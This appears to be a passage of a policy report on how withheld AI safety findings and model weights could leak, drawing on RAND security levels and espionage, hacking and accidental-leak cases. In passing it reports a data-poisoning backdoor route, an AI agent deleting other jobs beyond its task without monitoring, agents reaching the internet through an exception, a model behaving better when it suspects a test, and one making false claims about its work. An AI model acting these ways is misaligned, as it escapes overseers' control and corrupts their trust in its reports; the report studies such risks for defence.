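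A rival can only guess at more than that. The NSA told operators to find and remove several methods, including some that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies use widely. It didn't claim that anyone had broken these methods, and it had never approved them for these networks, so a rival can't assume that the list shows which ones are weak. The NSA also suggested RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap where an upgrade isn't yet possible. This might be a sign that long RSA keys are still safe, but 3,072 bits was already the agency's minimum under its older rules. The timing is just as ambiguous. New equipment for these networks must resist quantum computers from 1 January 2027, so the agency had a reason to issue advice in December whatever the AI companies had found.

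Three days later, the companies revealed more than the government had. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that the discoveries were theirs and said that researchers at the two companies had made them separately, "in recent months, while testing unreleased models". The weaknesses came from the underlying mathematics rather than a programming error, and they didn't affect the US government's post-quantum standards.

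The most useful word in that statement for a rival is probably "separately". One discovery might have depended on a brilliant employee or a lucky attempt, but two suggest that people who know what to ask have a fair chance of finding such a weakness with a strong enough model. Chinese models have lagged US ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security. If general ability is what counts, a Chinese company might be able to repeat the discovery within about a year, although the seven-month figure compares released models and the ones used here were unreleased.

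This may be why the companies said they were "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines" (quoted in Raw Story's *'Take this seriously'*, 2026). A rival that knew the exact dates could estimate which generation of models had been good enough, and so how far its own models still had to go.

An analyst who distrusted every official statement could also have drawn a conclusion from the companies' upgrade schedules. Anthropic and OpenAI said they were bringing forward the upgrade of their own systems "from several years out to the first half of 2027". Cloudflare, whose chief executive had said that the company "can't give you all the details yet", also moved its target forward to 2027. Upgrades on that scale are expensive, and companies that know the details rarely spend the money without a reason.

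Cryptographers everywhere have been trying to break RSA and elliptic curves for decades, so people already knew, without hearing it from the NSA, that these were worth attacking. The new information was that current AI models can make some progress on them.

#### Why warn at all?

The US government briefed some companies privately, but it could hardly have limited the warning to the most important operators. Public-key cryptography is built into almost every browser, phone and bank, and somebody has to upgrade each of them. Thousands of organisations can't carry out an urgent change without being told it is urgent. And if Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft had all hurried to replace their encryption without explanation, foreign services would have drawn Flyorov's conclusion.

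The companies gave another reason for disclosure when they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". If a rival is likely to find the same weaknesses within a year or two, the United States gains little by staying silent, and defenders lose time they need.

The NSA's warning also made its own spying harder, because its advice to abandon the older methods is as useful to China and Russia as to the United States. If the agency had wanted to exploit the discoveries for as long as possible, it would have had a motive to say nothing. Its public warning suggests that it put defence first in this case, perhaps because it expected others to catch up, though it may also know of targets that will be slow to upgrade.

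Publicity can't protect messages that a foreign service has already copied, which stay secret only as long as the service lacks the method for decrypting them. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes Philip Reiner, head of the Institute for Security and Technology, as saying that stolen data is "now on an even tighter clock than before".

The decision to announce the weaknesses and withhold the method therefore makes sense, but keeping the method secret will be difficult. The companies have to protect it for as long as the old messages are worth reading, which could be decades for diplomatic or medical records, and the announcement has shown rivals which two companies have something worth stealing. They say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

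## How is withheld information stolen or leaked?

A rival that wants the secret method for breaking encryption but can't work it out itself has to steal it or wait for someone to reveal it by accident. The RAND study of technical know-how by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues lists 44 ways this could happen, in nine groups. They range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, planted job candidates, hidden microphones and, in the extreme case, soldiers taking over the building.

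Thirty-eight of the routes come from an earlier RAND study of how attackers might steal model weights. Five of the six new routes depend on somebody seeing, hearing or remembering information: former employees, conversations steered to draw out information, looking over someone's shoulder, surveillance from outside a building, and devices hidden inside it. The sixth is a poisoned model, in which an attacker tampers with the training data so that the model copies secrets to a less protected place when it encounters a certain trigger.

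The researchers asked experts how feasible each route would be for five classes of attacker, which they call operational capacities (OC).

| Level | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal group, or an insider | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
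| OC4 | Intelligence service on a standard operation | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | One of the most capable states, on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

An insider usually has far less money and skill than a criminal group, but RAND puts the two in the same category because insiders start with access and because defending against either takes a similar investment.

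RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 operations a year at OC4 but only a handful at OC5. A foreign service is unlikely to use one of its few OC5 operations to steal a list of jailbreaks. It may not need one, because the experts rated attacks through people, and through weaknesses in the defender's own staff and procedures, as highly feasible for attackers at every level. They thought even an amateur could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, gullible employees, former employees or tampered open-source software.

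These ratings are informed opinion. Twenty specialists took part, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing. Three specialised in human intelligence and only one in AI safety. They gave yes-or-no answers, which the researchers added up and converted to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that most of the experts thought a route could work, not that it often does. The study refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about another subject, so outsiders can't see how close the votes were.

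### Why know-how is hard to guard

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that affect how hard a piece of know-how is to protect: its size, how many people need it, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can detect it.

Know-how is far smaller than model weights. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) estimated that a leading model's weights take up several terabytes, while an algorithmic secret may fit into one sentence. An attacker can memorize a sentence but has to copy terabytes across a network that somebody may be monitoring.

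Some methods that are nearly useless for stealing model weights, such as reading over someone's shoulder, are practical for stealing know-how. In a 2016 experiment that RAND cites, hired testers tried to pick up sensitive information by sight in the offices of 46 companies. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and nearly half the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The figure deserves some caution because the sponsor, 3M, sells privacy screens, and the companies weren't AI developers.

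The same idea usually exists in several forms, including code and the knowledge of engineers, so securing the code does not stop an engineer from explaining the idea to others. Some techniques leave no visible trace in the finished product, while others, such as having a model reason before it answers, are obvious once the product is on sale.

The researchers found no strong link between how valuable a secret is and how large or complicated it is. Their example is the attention mechanism, a central part of the transformer design used in modern language models. Workshop participants said that an idea this compact could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

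### Do safety findings leak in the same way?

RAND studied techniques for building AI, not safety findings, but the points about size, access and location apply well to both, as the route of the invented virus prompt shows. A set of 500 test questions is harder to memorise than a jailbreak but still tiny compared with a model. A list of unrepaired gaps in a company's defences may be easier to guard than the test questions or the jailbreak, since few people need to see all of it.

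Outsiders can test a released model themselves, so a rival would have most reason to use a spy for findings about unreleased models and for the list of gaps.

The motives for taking different kinds of information vary more than the routes. A training technique is worth money to a competitor, so an engineer who is changing jobs has more reason to take one than to take a list of requests a model failed to refuse. Toner told the senators that safety test results overlap very little with trade secrets, and that companies could disclose most results, in an appropriate way, without harming their competitiveness. Her argument was about commercial rivals, but an intelligence service that wanted to judge an unreleased model or plan a break-in would care about different things.

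Employees may also leak safety findings out of conscience, a motive that hardly applies to training methods. An employee who thinks the company is hiding a danger may tell a regulator, a member of Congress or a journalist. Toner wants the law to protect such people. RAND includes whistleblower protection among its basic security measures, because staff who can safely report a problem may also report a colleague who is stealing. A whistleblower's disclosure may well serve the public, but if a newspaper publishes it, foreign intelligence services can read it too.

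RAND's account of how secrets are stolen or leaked applies fairly well to safety findings, and probably better than its account of who would want them.

### Insiders

The former Google engineer whom a US court convicted in January 2026 is Linwei Ding. According to Toner, no earlier case about AI had led to a conviction under the Economic Espionage Act. Ding took the files in 2022 and 2023, many of them about the chips Google designs for AI. A Chinese start-up had offered him a job as its chief technology officer, according to Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024). The act applies to people who steal trade secrets intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, so the verdict doesn't establish that Beijing ordered the theft. Public accounts of the case mention hardware and software but not safety findings.

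Google was better prepared for this than most companies. Axios reported that it had invested in counter-espionage for years, while some smaller developers hadn't thought about the problem at all. Ding still took files in two successive years. He took them in bulk from company systems, leaving evidence that investigators could trace. An employee who memorised a jailbreak and repeated it to someone at home would leave much less evidence.

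The charge against Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026, concerns intercepting speech, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). RAND added hidden devices as one of the routes for stealing know-how, and specifically warned about recorders in rooms where people discuss sensitive work.

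The Western Journal's *Saudi National Caught by FBI Hiding Bug in Toilet Paper*, which draws on the department's announcement, dates the recorder's planting to about 28 September. OpenAI's security team found it on 30 September while sweeping the room. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026), prosecutors later told the court that executives used the room to brief government officials and had met officials there within days of the planting.

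Prosecutors also allege that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to join an AI project at home, and that a Saudi military official paid to fly Alfozan's family out of the United States after his arrest. The messages quoted in The Pulse of NH are about a job, not a recording.

OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That list leaves out conversations, which a microphone can record. A company might well use such a meeting to tell officials what an unreleased model had done in tests. Nobody has said publicly what the device recorded, if anything.

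People also take knowledge with them when they change employers. OpenAI and Apple have been in litigation over claims that poached employees took confidential files to their new jobs, Mint reports, and Elon Musk's xAI has made a similar claim. A court can order someone to return files, but what people remember is harder to deal with. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former employees may not realise that what they remember is confidential. A red-teamer who moves to another company will still have a rough sense of which approaches tend to get past refusals.

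### Intruders

Early in 2023, a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging and got into a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board. They didn't tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the breach from the *New York Times* in July 2024.

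Toner, who was on the board at the time, described the stolen material to the Senate as proprietary information about how OpenAI develops its AI. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the material included safety findings, but it may have, since researchers who discuss a new model are likely to mention how it behaves.

In this case, as far as anyone has said, the weights weren't stolen, but know-how leaked through a system employees used to talk to each other. This fits RAND's conclusion that ordinary weaknesses in laptops, accounts and messaging systems are a bigger threat to know-how than exotic spying equipment. A company can't lock down its chat system as easily as a server full of weights, because employees need chat to do their jobs.

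AI assistants can also leak withheld information. If a developer gives its staff an assistant that can search all the company's documents, an employee who isn't allowed to open a red-team report could ask the assistant to summarise it, without having to break the restrictions on the file. An intruder who had taken over the employee's account could do the same. In 2025 researchers demonstrated a related weakness in GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers, that let an attacker extract code and access keys from other people's private projects.

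### Accidents

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic published an update to Claude Code, its tool for programmers, and accidentally included a file from which anyone could reconstruct the tool's roughly half a million lines of source code. Copies spread online within hours. Anthropic attributed the leak to human error in packaging the release and said it had exposed no customer data or credentials.

The leaked code contained no model weights, but it did contain the software that Anthropic had built around the model to make it more useful for programming, the sort of know-how that RAND's study covers. Readers also found notes on unreleased models, including an unpublished test result showing how often one of them made false claims about its work. That result is far less sensitive than a measure of a model's ability to help with a biological weapon.

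Anthropic had made a more revealing mistake a few days earlier. A wrong setting in its website management system left unpublished drafts open to anyone who knew where to look. One draft announced Claude Mythos, a model the public didn't yet know about, and warned of its cybersecurity risks. The mistake exposed a withheld safety finding, the developer's own judgement that an unreleased model was dangerous, without the involvement of a spy, a hacker or a disloyal employee.

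Mistakes of this kind are also common outside AI. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 11% of reported US data breaches were unintentional disclosures by the organisation itself. A foreign service can exploit such a leak with almost no effort. However, the developer usually finds out about a leak, which is less true of a successful theft. It can then change a password or repair a safeguard, but it can't take back information about what a model can do.

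Researchers may also disclose information in conversation without realizing that someone is deliberately drawing it out of them, a technique intelligence officers call elicitation. For example, a friendly stranger at a conference dinner may ask a researcher whether the new safeguards are causing trouble, then disagree with the answer so that the researcher gives an example to prove the point. RAND's experts were particularly worried about human approaches of this sort, partly because AI researchers come from a culture that rewards open discussion.

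Mint reports that OpenAI has warned its employees about people who offer them money, eavesdrop in cafés or try to seduce them, and that staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. Such warnings can help against a clumsy approach, but they are less likely to help when a question sounds like normal professional curiosity, because a researcher who refused to discuss anything technical would have trouble doing the job.

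### Suppliers

Mercor supplies leading US developers with training data, much of it written or graded by specialists it hires. According to Toner, hackers broke into its systems in spring 2026 and took four terabytes of data. Toner thought much of it could probably help train advanced models. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected by tampering with an open-source software package.

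AI developers and their suppliers build on large amounts of free software written by strangers, so an attacker who corrupts one popular component may get into many companies at once. RAND's experts gave this kind of attack high scores for every class of attacker. Attacks through hardware are much harder because they require access to factories or shipments.

Toner didn't mention safety tests among the stolen data, but a supplier like Mercor could plausibly hold some, because developers need the same kinds of experts to write difficult test questions and judge the answers. If the supplier's copy were stolen, the questions would no longer be secret, even if the developer had guarded its own copy perfectly. The developer might also depend on the supplier to tell it about the theft.

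RAND also lists cloud providers, messaging services, security firms and consultants among the outsiders who may hold a developer's secrets. A well-funded intelligence service can set up its own supplier, or invent a research partnership or conference, so that developers give it access. Breaches of government networks can also expose findings that developers share with officials.

### Are Chinese spies already inside?

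Jacob Coxon, who spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said on Patrick Bet-David's podcast in October 2026 that China already had spies in both companies. Asked how sure he was, he answered "90%", according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He had resigned that September with a public warning that both companies were racing towards AI that could improve itself.

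He offered little evidence for his claim. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro* (2026) reports that he said people inside the companies talked about the subject, sometimes as a joke, and that the companies didn't run background checks on their employees. He accused nobody by name, said he didn't want a witch hunt, and admitted that he wasn't an expert on security procedures. Office talk shows that employees suspect something, and weak vetting means that a spy could get in, but neither is evidence that one did.

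Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy and cybersecurity, called the claim irresponsible, according to Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*. He has a point, because an accusation without a name or an incident can't be tested, and suspicion is likely to fall on everyone who resembles the supposed spy. Antena 3 cites figures from the think tank MacroPolo that put researchers from China at 38% of the top AI researchers working in the United States, and Americans at 37%. Coxon himself said that he expected a ban on Chinese citizens in these jobs, and that this would be sad because they were his friends.

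The claim may be irresponsible and still be true, but it is weaker than it sounds. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 8,000 employees, each equally likely to be secretly working for Chinese intelligence, a chance of only about one in 3,500 per employee would make it 90% likely that at least one was a spy. That spy might work in sales and have no access to red-team reports on unreleased models. Coxon didn't estimate the probability that China has somebody who can read those reports.

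Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that he also assumed foreign spies had already had some success obtaining sensitive information from US developers, according to Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies*. He was calling for government help at the time, which gave him a reason to stress the danger. Randy Watt, whose firm assesses threats for companies, told Mint after Alfozan's arrest that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". That is a rule of thumb from someone who has a commercial interest in the threat, and a single arrest doesn't show how many others there are.

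### How much does the number of people matter?

RAND's advice to limit access rests on the idea that each additional person adds some risk. A simple calculation gives a sense of how quickly the risk could grow. Assume that everyone who knows a secret has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year, on purpose or by mistake, and that these chances are independent. The figure of 0.5% is invented, since nobody has measured the real one. With *n* holders, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

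1 − 0.995ⁿ

This comes to about 10% for 20 holders and about 63% for 200. In the invented virus-prompt case, where 39 people had seen the exact wording, it would be about 18%.

The risk of a leak grows with time, just as it grows with the number of people who know the secret. If 20 people keep a secret for ten years, the chance of a leak is 63%, the same as for 200 people in one year. Keeping a jailbreak secret for the month it takes engineers to fix it therefore carries little risk, while the risk for the encryption method would be high if it had to stay secret for decades.

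But the chances aren't really independent. People who share a secret usually share a chat system, a building and an employer, so one event can expose all of them at once. Suppose that 0.4 percentage points of each person's 0.5% risk come from a break-in to the shared chat system, and only 0.1 is personal. The chance of a leak with 200 holders then drops from 63% to about 18%, although each person's risk is still 0.5%. Cutting the list of readers would reduce the company's risk somewhat, but never below the 0.4% from the chat system. An intruder who got into that system might also get every finding that anyone had ever posted there.

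Other effects increase the risk. A foreign service looks for employees with debts, a grievance or relatives it can threaten, and if one approach fails it can try someone else. A larger group gives it more choice, so the risk may depend more on the most vulnerable holder than on the average one. People may also become more careless as the group grows, because someone on a list of 200 can assume that suspicion will fall on others, whereas each of three holders knows a leak would be traced quickly.

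The formula also counts every leak, including one to a spouse or a journalist. Only some leaks reach a foreign intelligence service, and the service then has to recognise what it has.

### Thefts that nobody discovers

None of these cases shows a foreign intelligence service obtaining a safety finding. This is only limited evidence that none has done so, because the public hears mainly about spies who fail. If ten thefts had occurred, and each had a one-in-twenty chance of becoming public, there would still be about a 60% chance that outsiders had heard of none.

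Some methods are also more likely to stay hidden than others. Ding's bulk copying and the device behind OpenAI's television left physical or digital traces, while a conversation at a conference leaves hardly any. The known cases therefore probably make file theft look more important than it is, and conversation less important.

Even methods that leave traces can go unnoticed for years. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, and the Americans didn't find it until 1952. RAND researchers estimated in 2017 that an average of 6.9 years passed between an attacker discovering a software flaw and someone else publicly disclosing it. A company may also know about a theft and keep quiet, as OpenAI did for more than a year after the forum break-in.

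The number of known cases also depends on how hard agencies look for them, and the former officials who testified to Congress in July 2026 thought that US agencies were behind. DiMolfetta reports that the White House had ordered security agencies to help protect US AI but hadn't set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it had ordered for quantum technology. With so little searching, we would expect a short list of known spies whether there were many or few.

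The lack of known cases isn't evidence for Coxon's claim either, since we would see much the same thing if there were no spies. Better evidence might come from a defector, a captured document or a court case. Some thefts may never produce such evidence, because an employee who was coaxed into talking over dinner may not know he gave anything away.

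## Can a developer keep a secret from a determined state?

A company may never learn of a theft, so it can't judge its defences by counting thefts. RAND's researchers instead ask which attacker a set of defences should be able to stop. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and defined five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a matching scale for know-how, ISL1 to ISL5. The levels on both scales correspond to RAND's five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5. A company at level 3 should usually stop a criminal group (OC3) but not an intelligence service on a standard operation (OC4).

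| Level | Should usually stop | Weights (SL) | Know-how (ISL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions, such as software updates and strong passwords | The same basics for laptops, documents and chat |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Good industry practice | Good industry practice, with the first limits on who sees what |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Central control of copies, and interfaces that let staff use the weights without copying them | Formal classification of documents, a programme against insider threats, separated networks, checks on suppliers |
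| 4 | Intelligence services on standard operations | Isolated storage, with tight limits on how much data can leave | Shielded rooms, government-standard vetting, limits on travel and communication |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top priority | Completely isolated networks and specially developed hardware | Stricter forms of the measures at level 4, with smaller compartments |

RAND doesn't say which level a company should reach. A company that thinks spies mainly want its weights might reasonably aim for SL4 and settle for ISL2.

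The tester in the invented virus-prompt case would hardly notice the rules at the lower levels. She would log in with a security key and post the wording in a private channel. At ISL3 she would have to label the finding by sensitivity, and only named colleagues could open it. Someone would also watch for employees who download unusual numbers of reports. At ISL4 she might have to leave her phone outside a room whose walls block the faint signals that computers give off. She couldn't show the wording to the contract biologist until he had passed government-standard vetting, and she might need permission to attend a conference.

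Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think leading developers may already do much of what ISL1 and ISL2 require, and that a company could reach ISL3 and still be run like a normal company. They expect ISL4 and ISL5 to change how a company works, and think some of the measures those levels require may be impossible without government help.

### Locking up weights and findings

A company can let people use a model without letting them read its weights. When a customer asks Claude a question, the model runs on a guarded server and only the answer leaves it. RAND points out that most staff don't need to read the full weights either.

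A thief could still try to copy the model's weights, but the size of the file helps the defenders. If a company allowed only 10 gigabytes a day to leave the network that holds the weights, smuggling out a two-terabyte model would take 200 days. At the same rate, smuggling out 500 test questions of 1,000 characters each would take less than five seconds.

A finding, by contrast, is usually useful only if somebody reads it. Managers can't delay a release because of a test result they don't know about. In some cases, a developer could partly avoid this problem. For example, it could keep its known jailbreaks in a locked system that tries them on each new filter and reports only how many got through. That would be enough for routine checks, but an engineer who wanted to know why a jailbreak got through would still have to see it.

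RAND's main recommendation for protecting know-how is compartmentalisation, which means splitting information so that each person sees only what the job requires. This limits what a spy can take, though it doesn't make a spy less likely. If 200 employees can all read 100 findings, one spy can take all 100. Dividing the employees into ten groups, each with access to ten different findings, reduces that to ten. The company also has to separate the groups' chat channels and storage, or a single break-in could still expose everything.

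In 2024, OpenAI began limiting which staff could discuss a project, according to Babel's summary of a *Financial Times* report based on sources at the company. OpenAI called the policy "information tenting". Staff developing its o1 model, code-named Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing the project in shared offices. The company also moved much of its technology onto offline computers, installed fingerprint scanners, and blocked unapproved internet connections.

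Exceptions can weaken rules of this kind, as happened in the summer of 2026, when an exception for a package server gave OpenAI's agents a way to the internet.

Keeping the findings secret also achieves little if the weights are easy to steal. A rival with a copy of an unreleased model could train away its refusals and run the tests itself, without seeing the developer's report.

### Where do OpenAI and Anthropic stand?

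On 4 December 2026, two days after the NSA's encryption warning, the *Financial Times* reported that both companies were at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale. Daily Sabah notes that the newspaper relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter and that Reuters couldn't verify the report. The use of RAND's scale doesn't mean RAND has inspected either company.

Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council, has closely studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic. Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that she said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what they would need against China. Rosen, who now directs research at an AI policy think tank, wants the government to give them classified threat assessments and expert help. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA,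 put more of the responsibility on the companies, which she said "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* reports that Anthropic accepted the need to invest more in defending against advanced state attackers and called protecting the strongest models a matter of national security. OpenAI said security was a priority and that it had many layers of protection, some using AI.

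Anthropic's risk reports are better evidence than the unnamed sources. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had designed its protections to stop most attackers who don't work for a state. It calls this standard ASL-3, which is on a different scale from RAND's SL3. The standard doesn't cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with the resources of a state, or "sophisticated insiders".

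Anthropic uses the last phrase for anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. An ordinary engineer with the right job could qualify, not only a trained spy. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as well as criminal groups. The two scales don't match exactly, but Anthropic's description of its own defences fits a rating just below SL3 quite well.

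Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and advanced state attackers again in August. It added that no leading developer could yet withstand them, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document. The company expects the job to get harder for three reasons:

- It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies.
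- AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defenders are improving their practices.
- As developers make it harder to copy a model through its answers or to use it anonymously, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

Anthropic lists the same ten controls on its weights in both reports, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that a second employee must approve access. In February it marked a redaction on only the approval rule. In August it redacted caveats on six controls without identifying which six. A foreign analyst can therefore learn that more than half of the controls have some limitation, but can no longer tell which ones.

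One incident in the August report shows how a theft could go unnoticed. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Automatic monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the agent's helpers, and Anthropic found out only because one of the helpers deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check. If the agent had copied documents instead, Anthropic might not have noticed. It has since added controls that would probably have stopped the agent, but automatic monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive computers, according to ai.rud.is.

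An SL rating also covers only the theft of weights. The Next Web reports that in April 2026 a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an access key, which they used for models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key also let them use Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the general public, without the filters that block biological questions. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of a tip from an outsider. Nobody took the weights, but a foreign service with the same key could have run its own safety evaluation of the model, with fewer filters than a paying customer would face.

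Bengio and colleagues reported that no theft of a leading model's weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, and none appears to have become public in the year since. However, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time was permanently leaked. The models belonged to Meta and the French company Mistral, and there is no public sign that a foreign intelligence service was behind either leak.

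The consultancy Gladstone AI told TIME that officials and data-centre operators had described an attack on a top US company's AI data centre in which intellectual property was stolen. TIME's *Exclusive Report* doesn't name the company or say whether the stolen material included weights. Gladstone advises the US government on AI security, so it has a professional interest in the problem.

### Is SL5 within reach?

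Sella Nevo, who worked on both of RAND's scales, has proposed a national sprint to reach SL5, and the *SL5 Standard* (2026) sets out requirements for that level. But in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang consider security that could withstand a superpower implausible, and prefer to rely on deterrence between states.

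The two sides are arguing about slightly different things. RAND defines SL5 as a system that could plausibly be claimed to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which is a lower standard than stopping all of them. A company that stopped four out of five such operations could meet SL5, but a state that made three independent attempts would still have a 49% chance of getting the secret at least once.

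Some of what SL5 requires already exists. Anthropic supplies special versions of Claude to US officials on Amazon's networks for secret and top-secret work, where every user needs a security clearance and an approved network connection. This shows that a developer can run a strong model in isolation, though with drawbacks. In February 2026, the most capable model behind these versions was Claude Sonnet 4.5, while ordinary customers could use the stronger Opus 4.6, and Anthropic did not monitor how officials used the government versions.

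Serving a few thousand officials is also much easier than serving the public. RAND notes that a commercial model has to be online all the time, which limits how far a company can isolate it. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone, warned that dozens of data centres could become "stranded assets" because their owners couldn't upgrade the buildings to the necessary standard. Many data-centre parts come mostly or only from China, so a developer worried about Chinese espionage would have to find other suppliers or check its purchases very carefully.

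The agencies that would have to help also have an imperfect record. Edward Snowden, a contractor with a security clearance, took a huge collection of documents from the NSA in 2013. Three years later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's hacking tools. These cases are a good reason to doubt promises of complete security, but we can't use them to estimate how often strict security fails, because the secrets the NSA has kept go unreported.

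A developer might be able to keep safety findings secret without protecting a whole data centre. A test with 5,000 exchanges can run on a few machines in one guarded room, where a small team can also write up the results. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be moving towards this arrangement for their research on breaking encryption. The room would protect the test questions, the methods and the report. But a rival could still steal the weights from somewhere else and repeat the test, unless the developer protected every other copy of the model equally well.

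### What would it cost?

Rosen said stronger security would slow the companies down and have a real economic cost, according to UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*. The security experts cited there blame the present weaknesses on expense, competition, and the government's lack of involvement.

Suppose strict security slows a company's research by 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration. The company then loses 2.4 months of progress a year. If a complete theft would wipe out US models' lead of roughly seven months over Chinese ones, the security saves more time than it loses, on average, only if it cuts the yearly chance of such a theft by more than about 34 percentage points. This rough calculation leaves out a great deal, including the danger of a hostile government running a stolen model without safeguards, which might justify a much larger slowdown.

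The company and the country would also weigh this trade-off differently. The company's closest competitors are probably American and less than seven months behind, so it could lose customers if it lost 2.4 months, even if the country gained from the added security. A company that tightened its security alone would bear most of the burden for a benefit that others share, which is the best argument for Neuberger's view that the government should require all the companies to do it.

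This trade-off is harder to justify if the aim is only to protect safety findings, because a stolen evaluation report would give a rival far less than seven months of progress.

#### Vetting and foreign staff

A US security clearance normally requires US citizenship, and vetting can take many months. By MacroPolo's count, Americans make up little more than a third of the top AI researchers working in the United States. Developers that hired only people who could get a clearance might lose more than half of the researchers they most want, although some born abroad have become citizens.

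Developers could lose fewer researchers by vetting only the people who handle the most sensitive material. But that group may include many of the best researchers, and a foreign-born specialist who can never join it has a reason to work elsewhere. Babel also reports worries about growing xenophobia in US technology companies, which employ many skilled people of Asian origin.

Turning people away can move knowledge to a rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the US government withdrew his clearance because it suspected him of communist ties, then kept him in the country for five years. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile development. His case is extreme, but a rejected AI researcher would also take his knowledge with him, without committing theft.

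Citizenship does not guarantee loyalty, as Snowden's case shows. The case for checking individuals for debts, undisclosed foreign contacts and unusual downloads is much stronger than the case for banning one nationality, especially for people who can read reports on unreleased models. Such checks can reveal signs of risk in a particular person, whereas a ban treats thousands of people as suspects and leaves everyone else unexamined.

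### What happens to safety work?

Compartmentalisation is a particular problem for safety work, because people can spot some dangers only by combining two findings. One team may find that a model behaves better when it suspects a test, while another relies on test results to decide that the model is safe. If neither team knows what the other has found, the company may release a model it shouldn't.

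The 100 findings in the earlier example form 4,950 pairs. If each of the ten groups sees only its own ten findings, it can compare 45 pairs, so the groups together can compare 450. Nobody can notice a connection in the other 91% of pairs. Most pairs have no connection worth noticing, but the company can't know in advance which ones do.

Secrecy can also make faults harder to find. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for dangerous biological requests were not blocking anything in the traffic from its data contractors, about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. The setting that caused this also turned off the record of what the filters would have caught. Anthropic later reviewed the stored conversations and found no evidence of worrying misuse. Nothing suggests that compartmentalisation caused the mistake, but allowing fewer people to look for such faults is unlikely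 to reveal them sooner.

Stricter secrecy rules could also slow the response to an emergency. The OpenAI staff who misjudged the alarm in June 2026 at least knew that an evaluation was running, but under such rules they might not have been told.

Compartmentalization also prevents employees outside the compartment from objecting to a release over a result they have never seen. A company could use the same rules that keep findings from spies to hide an embarrassing one from its own staff.

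A developer can reduce these drawbacks by restricting details more tightly than conclusions. In the virus-prompt case, 39 people saw the exact wording. The company could instead give it to only eight people (the tester, the biologist, four engineers and two people at the outside evaluator) and tell everyone else what kind of failure it was and how serious. With the invented 0.5% risk per person, the chance of a leak in a year would fall from about 18% to about 4%, and everyone who had known about the failure would still know about it. The other sixteen engineers would be unable to notice if the same wording also defeated a filter they maintain, unless the company had a locked system to test for that automatically.

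This doesn't work when the conclusion is itself the secret, such as the finding that an unreleased model can break a common form of encryption. In that case, a company could appoint a few reviewers with access to everything to look for connections between compartments. It would have to choose them carefully, because they would be the people a foreign service most wanted to recruit.

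## Do outside testers and governments make leaks more likely?

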